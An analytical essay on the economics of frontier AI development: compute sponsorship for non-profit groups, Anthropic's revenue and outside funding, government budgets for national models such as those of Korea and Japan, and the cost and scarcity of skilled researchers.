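Non-profits and academic groups usually have no shares to sell and little revenue. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the summary of Cottier's 2022 research, identifies access to compute as the main obstacle to developing models like GPT-3. It ranks donated compute as the second most important factor that sped up their development, after publicity about GPT-3's capabilities.

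EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave lent it for free. CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage limited what the group could do, and it produced GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Sid Black, one of the model's main developers, thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the skills to match GPT-3 and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was probably too optimistic, since the team never faced the problems of a full-sized run.

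In 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, the international research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, a model of similar size with 176 billion parameters. Two French research agencies had given it €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Cottier concluded that in the West, sponsorship had only helped academic groups, independent groups and smaller companies catch up with where the leading laboratories had been in 2020. He thought larger gifts might one day make such a group a serious contender.

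The sponsors' motives partly explain why their gifts stayed small. CoreWeave was starting its cloud business and wanted to test its hardware and learn what large language models required. Google gave researchers free use of its TPU chips partly to advertise them. Testing and advertising can justify giving away a few million dollars of compute, but not a few billion. Anthropic now pays CoreWeave for computing on that larger scale.

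Sponsorship has grown since 2022, though much more slowly than the leaders' budgets. The largest recent example is probably the support for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over several years for Ai2 to develop open models, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half.

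Ai2's OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, performs nearly as well as the latest Qwen models of the same size, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*. Ai2 trained it on about 6 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost four times as many as GPT-3. Google had already used more than that to train PaLM in early 2022. In late 2025, the best-known non-profit model was therefore nearly four years behind the leaders in training compute, compared with two years for BLOOM.

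OLMo 3.1 is far more capable than PaLM, however, because researchers have learned to get much more out of the same compute. Non-profits have moved well beyond the level of 2020, mainly because methods, software and data improved for everyone, and only partly because sponsors gave them more chips.

Non-profits can now also build on models that companies give away. Ai2 made its image-reading model, MOLMo2, by adding vision to an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, and *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* reports that it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vision. A free model can be worth more to a non-profit than free chips, because the company has already paid for the training and the failed experiments. But the non-profit depends on companies continuing to publish good models, and it can't get ahead of the frontier by building on what they release.

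EleutherAI has mostly turned to datasets and research on how models work, where a small budget can achieve more. For a research group, this is often a better use of donated compute than trying to match the leading developers from far behind.

### Growing from sales

In *Questions for further investigation of AI diffusion* (2022), Cottier asks how the spread of AI models affects the behaviour of startups, large companies and government laboratories. A startup's behaviour depends largely on whether it can pay for frontier development from its own sales. Anthropic has come closer to this than any other startup.

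In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue and $34.5 billion of expenses, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Revenue covered 96% of its expenses, up from 46% in 2025. More than half of the expenses were for compute and infrastructure. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers. That left more than $13 billion, over twice what it spent on research compute, but it also had to pay its staff and the cloud companies' share of sales.

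Anthropic has also used surprisingly little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz noted in October 2026 that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which implies that the business had used about $10 billion more than it had brought in. The shortfall must have been nearer $14 billion at the end of 2025, because cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. According to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June.

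But Anthropic needed that $14 billion before its sales could support it. In 2023 it spent $433 million on compute, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, while its revenue had reached only about $100 million a year by December. In 2025, what remained of its revenue after inference costs would have paid for about a quarter of the rest of its spending, including research compute and staff. If Anthropic had spent only what it earned from sales in those years, it would have had to train much smaller models and would probably not have had the product that customers rushed to buy in 2026.

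Much of Anthropic's early money came from companies that wanted to sell it computing. Amazon's $8.0 billion of convertible notes equals more than half of the shortfall at the end of 2025. Amazon has also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and it has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, as Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report. This is compute sponsorship, like CoreWeave's much smaller gift to EleutherAI, but Amazon has a reason to provide billions because it gets a large customer and a share of the company.

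Anthropic accepted this money without giving its suppliers much control. The owners of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A startup with a weaker product might have to give a supplier votes or exclusive rights in return for the same help.

A startup with a leading product can pay for almost all of its frontier development from its own sales, but Anthropic needed several years of outside funding to get to that point. Its sales have still fallen slightly short of its costs in 2026, and they have to keep growing. Williams warned that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its compute commitments.

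A newcomer would also find it harder to repeat what Anthropic did. By September 2026, Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months, as Rijo reported. A newcomer would have to win such customers from a company with a much larger research budget. Safe Superintelligence and the other startups that raised $2 billion in 2025 had more than four times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023, but Anthropic now spends that 2023 amount on compute every four days.

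## What governments would pay for a frontier model

A government can raise far more money than a startup because it can tax and borrow, and its model doesn't have to earn a profit. In the formula for willingness to pay, a government that sells nothing has no captured revenue, so the value of a model comes from G, the gains other than sales, and V, the value carried over to the next model. As with a company that could license a rival's model, G should include only what the government can't get more cheaply in another way:

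G = benefit of its own model − net benefit of the best alternative

The net benefit of the alternative is its benefit minus what the country pays for it. Suppose a country would get $10 billion of benefits from its own model, or $9 billion from a foreign model with a licence fee of $0.5 billion. The net benefit of the licence is $8.5 billion, so G is only $1.5 billion.

### What a government could use instead

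Security is probably the best reason for a government to train a frontier model, because someone defending a computer network with last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker can find with a newer one. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cybersecurity as one reason for a frontier project planned for 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The government changed its thinking after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Korea can't count on buying the best model if the supplier may refuse to sell it. The United States has less to worry about because its own companies build the leading models and are subject to its laws.

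Secrecy is a weaker reason for a government to pay to train a frontier model. A government that doesn't want a foreign company to see its requests can run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can accept one that is some months behind the frontier.

Many governments also want assured access to AI in case foreign suppliers withdraw it, and they can value a domestic model as insurance against that. Suppose foreign models add $50 billion a year to a country's economy, and there is a 5% chance each year that it loses them for a year. The expected loss is $2.5 billion a year. If the country could fall back on open-weight models that preserve 70% of the benefit, the expected loss would fall to $0.75 billion a year, which is the most that a perfect domestic replacement would be worth. Having a domestic model that preserved 80% instead would be worth $0.25 billion a year.

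These values would be ten times as high if the chance of losing access were 50%, so a government's willingness to pay depends heavily on how much it trusts its suppliers. A government may also pay more than the expected loss, as people do for insurance. The calculation also leaves out the concessions a foreign government could demand just by threatening to cut off access.

Open-weight models aren't a perfect fallback either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. It also predicts that security agencies will oppose open-weight releases once the models become dangerous enough. If releases stopped, a government could keep running a model it had already downloaded, but that model would fall further behind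 each month.

Public research rarely requires a new frontier model. Scientists who use AI to analyse data or plan experiments need access to a good model and enough compute to run it. Researchers who study how training affects a model's behaviour need to train their own models, but they can learn a lot from smaller ones.

A government that wants AI to work well in its own language can usually adapt an open-weight model or pay for a small domestic one. Japan's Digital Agency has given its staff three domestic models to try, including Fujitsu's Takane, which has 32 billion parameters. The agency also hopes that government orders will create steady demand for domestic AI (*Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*). Such orders give developers revenue without the state paying for training.

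Industrial policy can justify larger sums, but again a government can subsidise companies, buy their products or invest in them. Japan wants more than 30% of a world robot market that it expects to be worth 60 trillion yen by 2040, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). If a domestic model raised Japan's share by one percentage point, Japanese companies would sell another 600 billion yen (about $3.7 billion) of robots a year. Only part of this would be a net gain, since the workers and factories could have made something else. Japan could also get some of the benefit by giving its robot makers a foreign model to adapt.

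### Whether public money is needed at all

*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes possible futures according to who pays to train AI models. It was written for RAND, an American research organisation, to help governments and companies decide when each way of funding makes sense. Some people whose views it describes think governments should coordinate national and global resources, because AI could bring enormous gains in productivity and well-being and give large advantages to whoever develops it first. Others think private investors may be able to raise enough money themselves.

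Private investors have done so well since that paper came out in June 2025 that a lack of money is now a poor argument for public funding, at least in the United States. Public money may also replace private money instead of adding to it. If a government gives a company $10 billion for a model, and the company would otherwise have spent $9 billion of its own on it, the country gets only $1 billion of extra development.

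But private investors pay for what a company can sell, so they have little reason to pay for a country's security or its access to AI in a crisis. They can also stop paying if they lose confidence, even if a government has come to depend on the models. A country with no frontier developer of its own also has little say over who gets the best models or when.

Governments could get more influence by owning part of a company. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), in frontier companies that benefit from public computing, contracts or energy support. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the idea has reached Washington. A non-voting stake would give taxpayers some of the profits, but it wouldn't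 give the government control over the models or a right to use them. A government that wants guaranteed access would do better to write it into a contract.

### The case for a multinational project

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", have to choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese models, the supplying state can take their data, restrict their access or impose worse terms of trade. If they limit their use of these models, they fall behind economically and militarily.

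Abecassis and colleagues compare four options for a country. Importing closed models is cheap at first but leaves the country vulnerable. Adopting open models makes it less dependent, but these models are more than six months behind. Supporting a national company is expensive and still likely to produce models behind the frontier. They therefore propose the fourth option, a partnership whose members pool their compute, data and researchers.

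Their economic argument is that countries can share the fixed cost of training. Ten countries that each train a similar model pay that cost ten times, but if they share one model, they pay it once together, and each still pays for its own use.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A large European country could afford either the run or the cluster once. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that no bridge power could afford the repeated runs and constant research needed to stay at the frontier without something like a war economy.

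A project with one $6.6 billion final training run a year would need roughly $66 billion of R&D compute a year if that run took a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI in 2024. If the project followed other developers and spent as efficiently as MiniMax, it would need about $29 billion. The table compares these amounts with approximate national output.

| Who pays | Yearly output, US$ trillions | Leader's budget, share of output | Follower's budget, share of output |
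|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.9 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 5 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| G7 countries without the US | about 20 | 0.3% | 0.15% |

Germany could pay for a strong follower if its government considered AI as important as the United States once considered the Moon landing. It would struggle to pay for a leader, and South Korea would struggle to pay for either. Together, the G7 countries outside the United States could fund a frontier project with a fairly small share of their output. Pooling money therefore makes sense for a group that wants to lead, but its largest members could do more alone than the argument for pooling implies.

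A partnership might not give its members the independence they are paying for. The proposal acknowledges that, in practice, it would rely on American chips. If Washington were willing to cut off access to American models, it might also block chip sales, so the members would still depend on the United States, for chips instead of models. They would be better off in one respect, because chips they already own would keep working, while a foreign company can cut off access to its models at once. But they would need new chips within a few years to stay near the frontier.

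They would also start with little computing power. The proposal puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It counts the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in the G7 countries outside the United States in October 2025. The true number must be higher, since the same data shows fewer chips in the whole United States than Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind alone was using two months later. But the partnership would still have to build most of its capacity.

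Speed is another difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues take CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They want independent managers to run the project so that members don't have to agree on every decision. But a frontier model may lose its lead in a few months, whereas an aircraft or a particle accelerator stays useful for decades. If members spent a year negotiating who pays and who gets access, several generations of models could come out in that time.

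Lack of money is only one reason national efforts have fallen short. *Airbus for AI*, another proposal for a joint project, attributes the struggles of countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom to regulation, fragmented markets and uncompetitive pay, as well as a lack of funding. A joint budget would do little about fragmented markets, and seven governments may find it harder than one to agree on high salaries.

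Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because members would gain data, infrastructure and skilled people. That may be true, but members could get most of those benefits by pooling money for a much cheaper project, so the benefits are a poor reason to pay for a frontier training run.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), suggests that companies develop the most advanced AI, with shareholders from all over the world, stronger corporate governance and rules set by governments. Other countries could then benefit without building their own models. Bostrom considers this more practical than the main alternatives. Governments can already do part of this by buying shares in Anthropic, which now trade publicly. At the listing price, the $66 billion that a leading project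 would need for one year of R&D compute would buy about 4% of the company.

Shares would give a country part of the profits from AI for as long as the company did well, but they wouldn't stop the US government from restricting exports of the company's best model. Bostrom's proposal should therefore appeal more to a country that is mainly worried about its economy than to one that is worried about its security.

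### What the United States could train at Apollo's scale

Spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, peaked at 0.4% of US GDP. NASA's budget reached about 0.8% during the Apollo programme. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI article, calculates that the same shares of the 2025 economy would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year. It then estimates what a national project could train by the end of 2027 if the government pooled private companies' AI chips and spent on this scale.

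They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on chips. In 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 bought 22 billion operations per second, and they expected that figure to rise by 30% a year. The chips would run for 100 days at 40% utilisation, using a less precise number format that doubles their speed. This gives a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the same calculation would give half as many operations.

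As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and estimated that the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. With all of them, the project could train a model using about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. A training run of that size would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok-3, then the largest known run, and would happen about two years earlier than existing trends implied.

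The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get that much, because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, could speed this up.

Time may be a more serious obstacle than power. Developers usually test their methods on progressively larger runs, and a project that jumped to 500 times the previous record would have to skip or rush some of these. Berg and Ho also warn that such a large order could push up the price of chips, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply when the government most wanted them.

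Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 2.4% of US GDP and three times the Apollo program's peak share. The government could therefore enlarge a single training run more by concentrating chips that companies already own than by buying more chips. Berg and Ho estimated that this step alone would bring the largest run forward by about a year.

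Past megaprojects are a poor guide to what a government would pay for AI, though they show what it can pay in an emergency. No company was offering to sell the United States an atomic bomb in 1942 or a Moon landing in 1961, so the government had to pay the whole cost or go without. Now it can buy access to frontier models that investors have paid for. Even if AI is worth more to the government than Apollo was, G may be small because buying access is such a good alternative.

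The United States also made these efforts during a world war and a race with the Soviet Union, and its willingness to pay didn't last. NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966 and was already falling before the first crewed Moon landing. A frontier AI project has no comparable end point, since another developer will soon have a better model.

Berg and Ho's calculation assumes that politicians would support a national project, but they don't predict that one will happen. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a study by the think tank IAPS, gives some idea of how likely that support is. Participants in a three-hour workshop put the chance that a US government-led project would be the first to build a very advanced AI system at 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. IAPS broke this down into a government-led consortium (14%), a single private contractor (9%),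 a government laboratory (4%), a nationalised company (4%) and a company acting under legal compulsion (3%). So participants mostly expected a government-led project to rely on companies to do the work.

### What governments have committed

By late 2026, most public money for AI was going to data centres, scientific projects and companies' products. Governments had put much less into training models.

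The US government's largest civilian AI programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), and it had grown to 297 projects by October (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). But Genesis pays for using AI in research, and its grants are far too small for frontier training. In October the department awarded $159 million to its more advanced "phase II" projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). There were twelve new projects in that phase, so the average was about $13 million.

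Some of the $5 billion may not be additional spending either. The office of the programme's head, Darío Gil, is reportedly diverting other research funds to Genesis, though Gil has denied this (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Abecassis and colleagues estimate China's spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion. This includes both government and company spending on data centres and chips, which have many uses. China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The state has invested in some of these companies, and several cities' investment funds bought shares in Z.ai in 2025.

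The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to computing, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Its plans include five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) reported that the European Commission also announced a plan in June 2026 to make Europe less dependent on American technology. The EU could direct some of these resources to a single model, though none of this is budgeted for one. If it gave one project 100,000 of the planned 500,000 chips for a year, the computing time would be worth about $1.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

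Canada's 2026 budget also proposes financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic data centre capacity for AI, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, this capacity would cost about $19 billion, though the government would presumably pay only part of it.

The United Kingdom is trying to help its AI companies by buying from them. Telecompaper's *UK govt launches Sovereign AI R&D Procurement competitions* describes a £100 million scheme that pays British startups to work on problems such as national security and hospital waiting lists. That sum would pay for little more than a day of Anthropic's computing. *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (Saran, 2026) reports that the government is also funding computer access for open-source developers.

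Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have used public money to train models, but on a small scale. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. They trained its largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100-class chips at 35% utilisation, this would take about 5 million chip-hours and cost $8 million to $15 million at ordinary rental prices. Apertus covers many languages and its developers published their training data, so it serves public research and local languages at a price most governments could afford.

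Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The UAE has since invested much more in data centres and, through the state-backed investor MGX, in American developers including OpenAI. This looks more like Bostrom's approach than a national frontier project.

### The two largest training budgets

Japan and South Korea have set aside billions of dollars for national models. Japan will give up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years to a group of companies led by SoftBank, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). It is providing 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 financial year, and the rest depends on progress. The group's company, Noetra, has 44 corporate investors and is developing a model for "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. 蕃新聞 reported that the money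 also covers about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips for a computing centre in Sakai, due to be ready in 2028.

Noetra hopes to use data from Japanese factories, which the leading American developers don't have. It isn't trying to beat those developers' models at everything they do. Japan is therefore paying for a large specialist model, and its budget may not show what it would pay for a general one.

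South Korea plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a more general model from March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The chip budget comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it probably also covers servers, networking and some running costs. Participating companies must match the public money with private funding, and the state will receive shares so that taxpayers benefit if the project succeeds. Parliament still has to approve the 2027 budget in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026).

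This is a large increase for Korea. In its existing competition for a national model, the government is lending three teams chips worth about 120 billion won ($89 million) for six months (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The competition began in 2025, aiming for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but officials now accept that those models have advanced too fast.

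The competition also shows that a government may want something other than the most capable model. The ministry eliminated Motif Technologies even though its model scored 47 on a widely used benchmark index, ahead of its rivals' 37, 35 and 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry gave 60% of the marks to the opinions of experts and users, who found the model less practical.

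The table compares the public budgets with Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $108 million a day.

| Programme | Public money, US$ billions | Period | Days of Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Noetra | up to 6.2 | five years | 57 |
| South Korea, frontier project | 3.5 | from March 2027 | 32 |
| South Korea, existing competition | 0.09 | six months | less than 1 |

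Japan's five-year budget would pay for about two months of Anthropic's computing. A government can avoid much of the cost of inference until its model has users, but Japan's money would still last at most about eight months at the rate Anthropic spent on research compute alone in the first half of 2026.

Comparing the number of chips gives a similar result. If each Rubin chip were equivalent to eight H100s, Korea's chips would equal 80,000 H100s and Japan's 220,000. Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s in December 2025, and it will probably have many more by the time these clusters are running.

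Korea's budget looks much better for a follower. The government wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, and its $3.5 billion is about 16 times what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. Even if Korea spread the cost of its chips over five years, it would spend more than twice as much a year as Z.ai did in that period. Whether Korea can match the Chinese models depends partly on hiring and partly on how much Z.ai and its rivals have increased their budgets since.

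Korean experts doubt that the goal is clear enough. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to use the new frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the older project with little purpose. The new project could lose its purpose in the same way, because Korean companies may prefer a better American or Chinese model unless the government gives them a reason to use the Korean one.

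Korea's $3.5 billion is about 0.18% of one year's national output, less than half the Manhattan Project's peak share. Japan's average of $1.2 billion a year is about 0.03%. Both governments could raise much more if they believed buying or adapting foreign models would leave them in serious danger, but so far they have budgeted as if these alternatives were fairly good.

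## Whether startups can hire the people they need

An actor faces a talent barrier if, even with the money for compute, it couldn't get enough skilled people to train the model it wants. Whether it faces one depends partly on how good the model must be and how soon the actor wants it, since a rich country or company could educate a great many researchers in twenty years.

### Telling a barrier from a cost

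An actor faces a talent barrier only if it couldn't assemble a capable team in time at any salary. One way to test for this is to imagine that the actor has unlimited money for compute and ask what would still stop it from training a frontier model. If it could hire a good team at salaries it could afford, skilled staff are a cost, even if a very high one, and belong in the budget alongside the chips. If it couldn't afford the salaries, it needs more money.

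Scarcity could cause such a failure. Suppose only 1,000 people have ever led part of a frontier training run, and a few large developers employ them all. Higher offers move these people between employers but can't produce more of them within a year or two. One startup with enough money could still hire 50 of them, but twenty startups could each do so only by hiring all 1,000, which would leave the large developers with none.

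A team may also know things that no single member knows. The engineer who keeps 50,000 chips running may not know how colleagues filtered the training text, or which failed experiments led them to that method. A startup that hires people one at a time gets pieces of this knowledge. If employees gradually leave a laboratory, eventually nobody still there may understand why its methods work.

A startup can fail to build a complete team even when each post looks fairly easy to fill. Suppose a project needs specialists in 20 areas and the startup has a 90% chance of filling each post within six months. If these chances are independent, it has only a 12% chance of filling all 20. With a 97% chance for each post, the overall chance would be 54%. This is one reason companies pay so much for groups that have already worked together.

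### Cottier's evidence from GPT-3

According to Rethink Priorities, Cottier's 2022 research found that a lack of machine-learning and engineering expertise was the second-largest obstacle to developing models like GPT-3, after access to compute. He was referring to the practical skill of training a large model, and thought a lack of people who could discover new methods was a smaller obstacle.

Cottier estimated that the GPT-3 project had a small core team of about 25 people and took around 92 days. Meta replicated the model with a core team of about 11 in 78 days. For models of this kind, compute made up about 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, with a 90% confidence interval of 64% to 98%. But Cottier warned that the low share for salaries doesn't prove that people were easy to find, because training enough experts takes time as well as money.

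Money could partly make up for inexperience. Cottier's cost formula put the compute for GPT-3 at just under $1 million for a top laboratory and about $8.6 million for a less efficient team. Cheaper hardware accounted for about half of this ninefold difference, so weaker skills alone made the project roughly four times as expensive. Cottier judged that four people could manage the expensive version if they had two years of experience between them with models of a billion parameters or more.

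A startup can easily afford to use four times as much compute as an experienced team would need when that team would spend only $1 million. But if an experienced team needed $2 billion of compute, the novice team would need $8 billion, more than almost any startup could raise. A lack of skill that was an inconvenience at GPT-3's scale could therefore rule out a frontier project. Unlimited money for compute would solve this problem if skill affected only efficiency, but a very large run can also fail in ways that extra chips don't fix.

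Free software reduced the need for scarce expertise. In 2019, Nvidia published Megatron-LM, a program for training one model across many chips. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could do the same using Megatron-LM. Several later developers, including Meta, built on the program. Sid Black of EleutherAI found it frustrating but was glad to have it.

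Cottier also estimated how much the need for talent would limit the number of developers. After DeepMind's 2022 scaling rules made GPT-3's performance cheaper to reach, he guessed that about 100 more developers would build such models by August 2024 if talent were no obstacle, and 20 once he allowed for talent. The second guess now looks too low, because Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories that had passed GPT-4, a much better model, by November 2024, and many more must have been able to match GPT-3.

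Cottier estimated that Google took about 18 months after GPT-3 became public to surpass it, while DeepMind took seven. Both had plenty of chips and experts, so a lack of money or skill doesn't explain Google's delay. They had been slower than OpenAI to recognise how useful such models were. An actor can have the talent it needs and still not train a model because it doesn't believe in the project.

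### What skilled staff cost

Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. This is much more than the 13% implied by Cottier's earlier estimate, partly because the later study counted employees' equity as well as their salaries.

Most of the pay at OpenAI is now in stock. It awarded $6 billion of stock in 2025, and its staff grew from about 3,000 to 4,000 in the second half of that year, according to Sevilla and colleagues. Visa filings suggest an average base salary of $310,000, to which they add about 40% for benefits. If OpenAI had an average of 3,000 employees over the year, the stock awards averaged about $2 million per employee, more than four times the cost of salary and benefits. Pay for research staff was still less than a third of OpenAI's research budget, because it spent even more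 on compute.

OpenAI's British subsidiary similarly spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). The total included £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, and the average cost per person was about twice the previous year's £1.1 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. Some of the increase in staff costs may therefore have come from the shares becoming more valuable, rather than from OpenAI offering more of them.

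Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That averages about $107,000 per person per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year, including people in sales and administration. Yet Sacra's *Anthropic* puts compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the same quarter, so staff made up only 15% of the combined total. Doubling everyone's pay would have cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue, much less than it spent on short-term compute.

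The following calculation suggests that a well-funded startup could afford such wages. If it hired 100 researchers on OpenAI's average terms for 2025, salaries and benefits would cost $43 million a year. That would be about 7% of its yearly budget if it had raised $2 billion to last three years. It would also have to give the researchers $200 million of shares a year, or 1.7% of a company valued at $12 billion.

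Startups would find it much harder to make a competitive offer to people who already work at a successful developer. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more.

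Many employees lose the shares they have not yet earned if they leave, so a new employer has to make up the loss. For example, a researcher might have to give up $10 million of Anthropic shares to join a startup, and might think the startup's shares have a one-in-four chance of keeping their value and will otherwise become worthless. The startup would then have to offer $40 million of its own shares to match that loss. Hiring 100 such researchers would take $4 billion of shares, a third of a $12 billion company. The startup could afford a few of these researchers, but probably not a whole team.

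Anthropic's listing may also make its employees easier for startups to hire. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford to join a startup because the work interests them, or to found one. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as grappling with what might happen when its staff become extremely rich, while it offers base salaries above $400,000 to compete for new hires.

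Past hiring also suggests that young companies can grow quickly. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Cohere, a developer with far less money, had grown from 150 to 275 after raising $435 million in total. Anthropic now has about 62 times as many people as it did at the start of that period.

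But headcount doesn't show how many of the new employees could lead a training run. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from 300 to about 800 people in the first seven or eight months of that year, and had then slowed its hiring because "talent density beats talent mass". If he is right, a startup gains little from hiring hundreds of ordinary engineers and needs to attract a few dozen of the people every developer wants.

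### Teams that formed quickly

Musk's xAI built a competitive team quickly. He announced the company in July 2023 with eleven co-founders, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November and the highly ranked Grok-2 in August 2024.

xAI shows that one very rich founder could assemble enough expertise in less than two years. But it also had experienced founders, a famous backer and an unusually large supply of chips at almost the same time, so money alone may not have been enough. A startup with the same budget but no experienced researchers might have taken much longer. At least half of xAI's twelve founders, counting Musk, had left by February 2026. The company also struggled to attract customers, so an outsider can't tell how much these departures hurt its models.

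DeepSeek is better evidence that a developer can train its own experts. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the people who wrote five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but that his company might be able to develop such people itself. He said the company's main problem was export controls on chips, and that money had never been a problem.

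According to Liang, DeepSeek had trouble getting chips but not talented staff. He had reason to flatter his employees, but the V3 model supports his claim, because the engineers who built it got a lot of performance out of restricted hardware without having learned how at an American laboratory.

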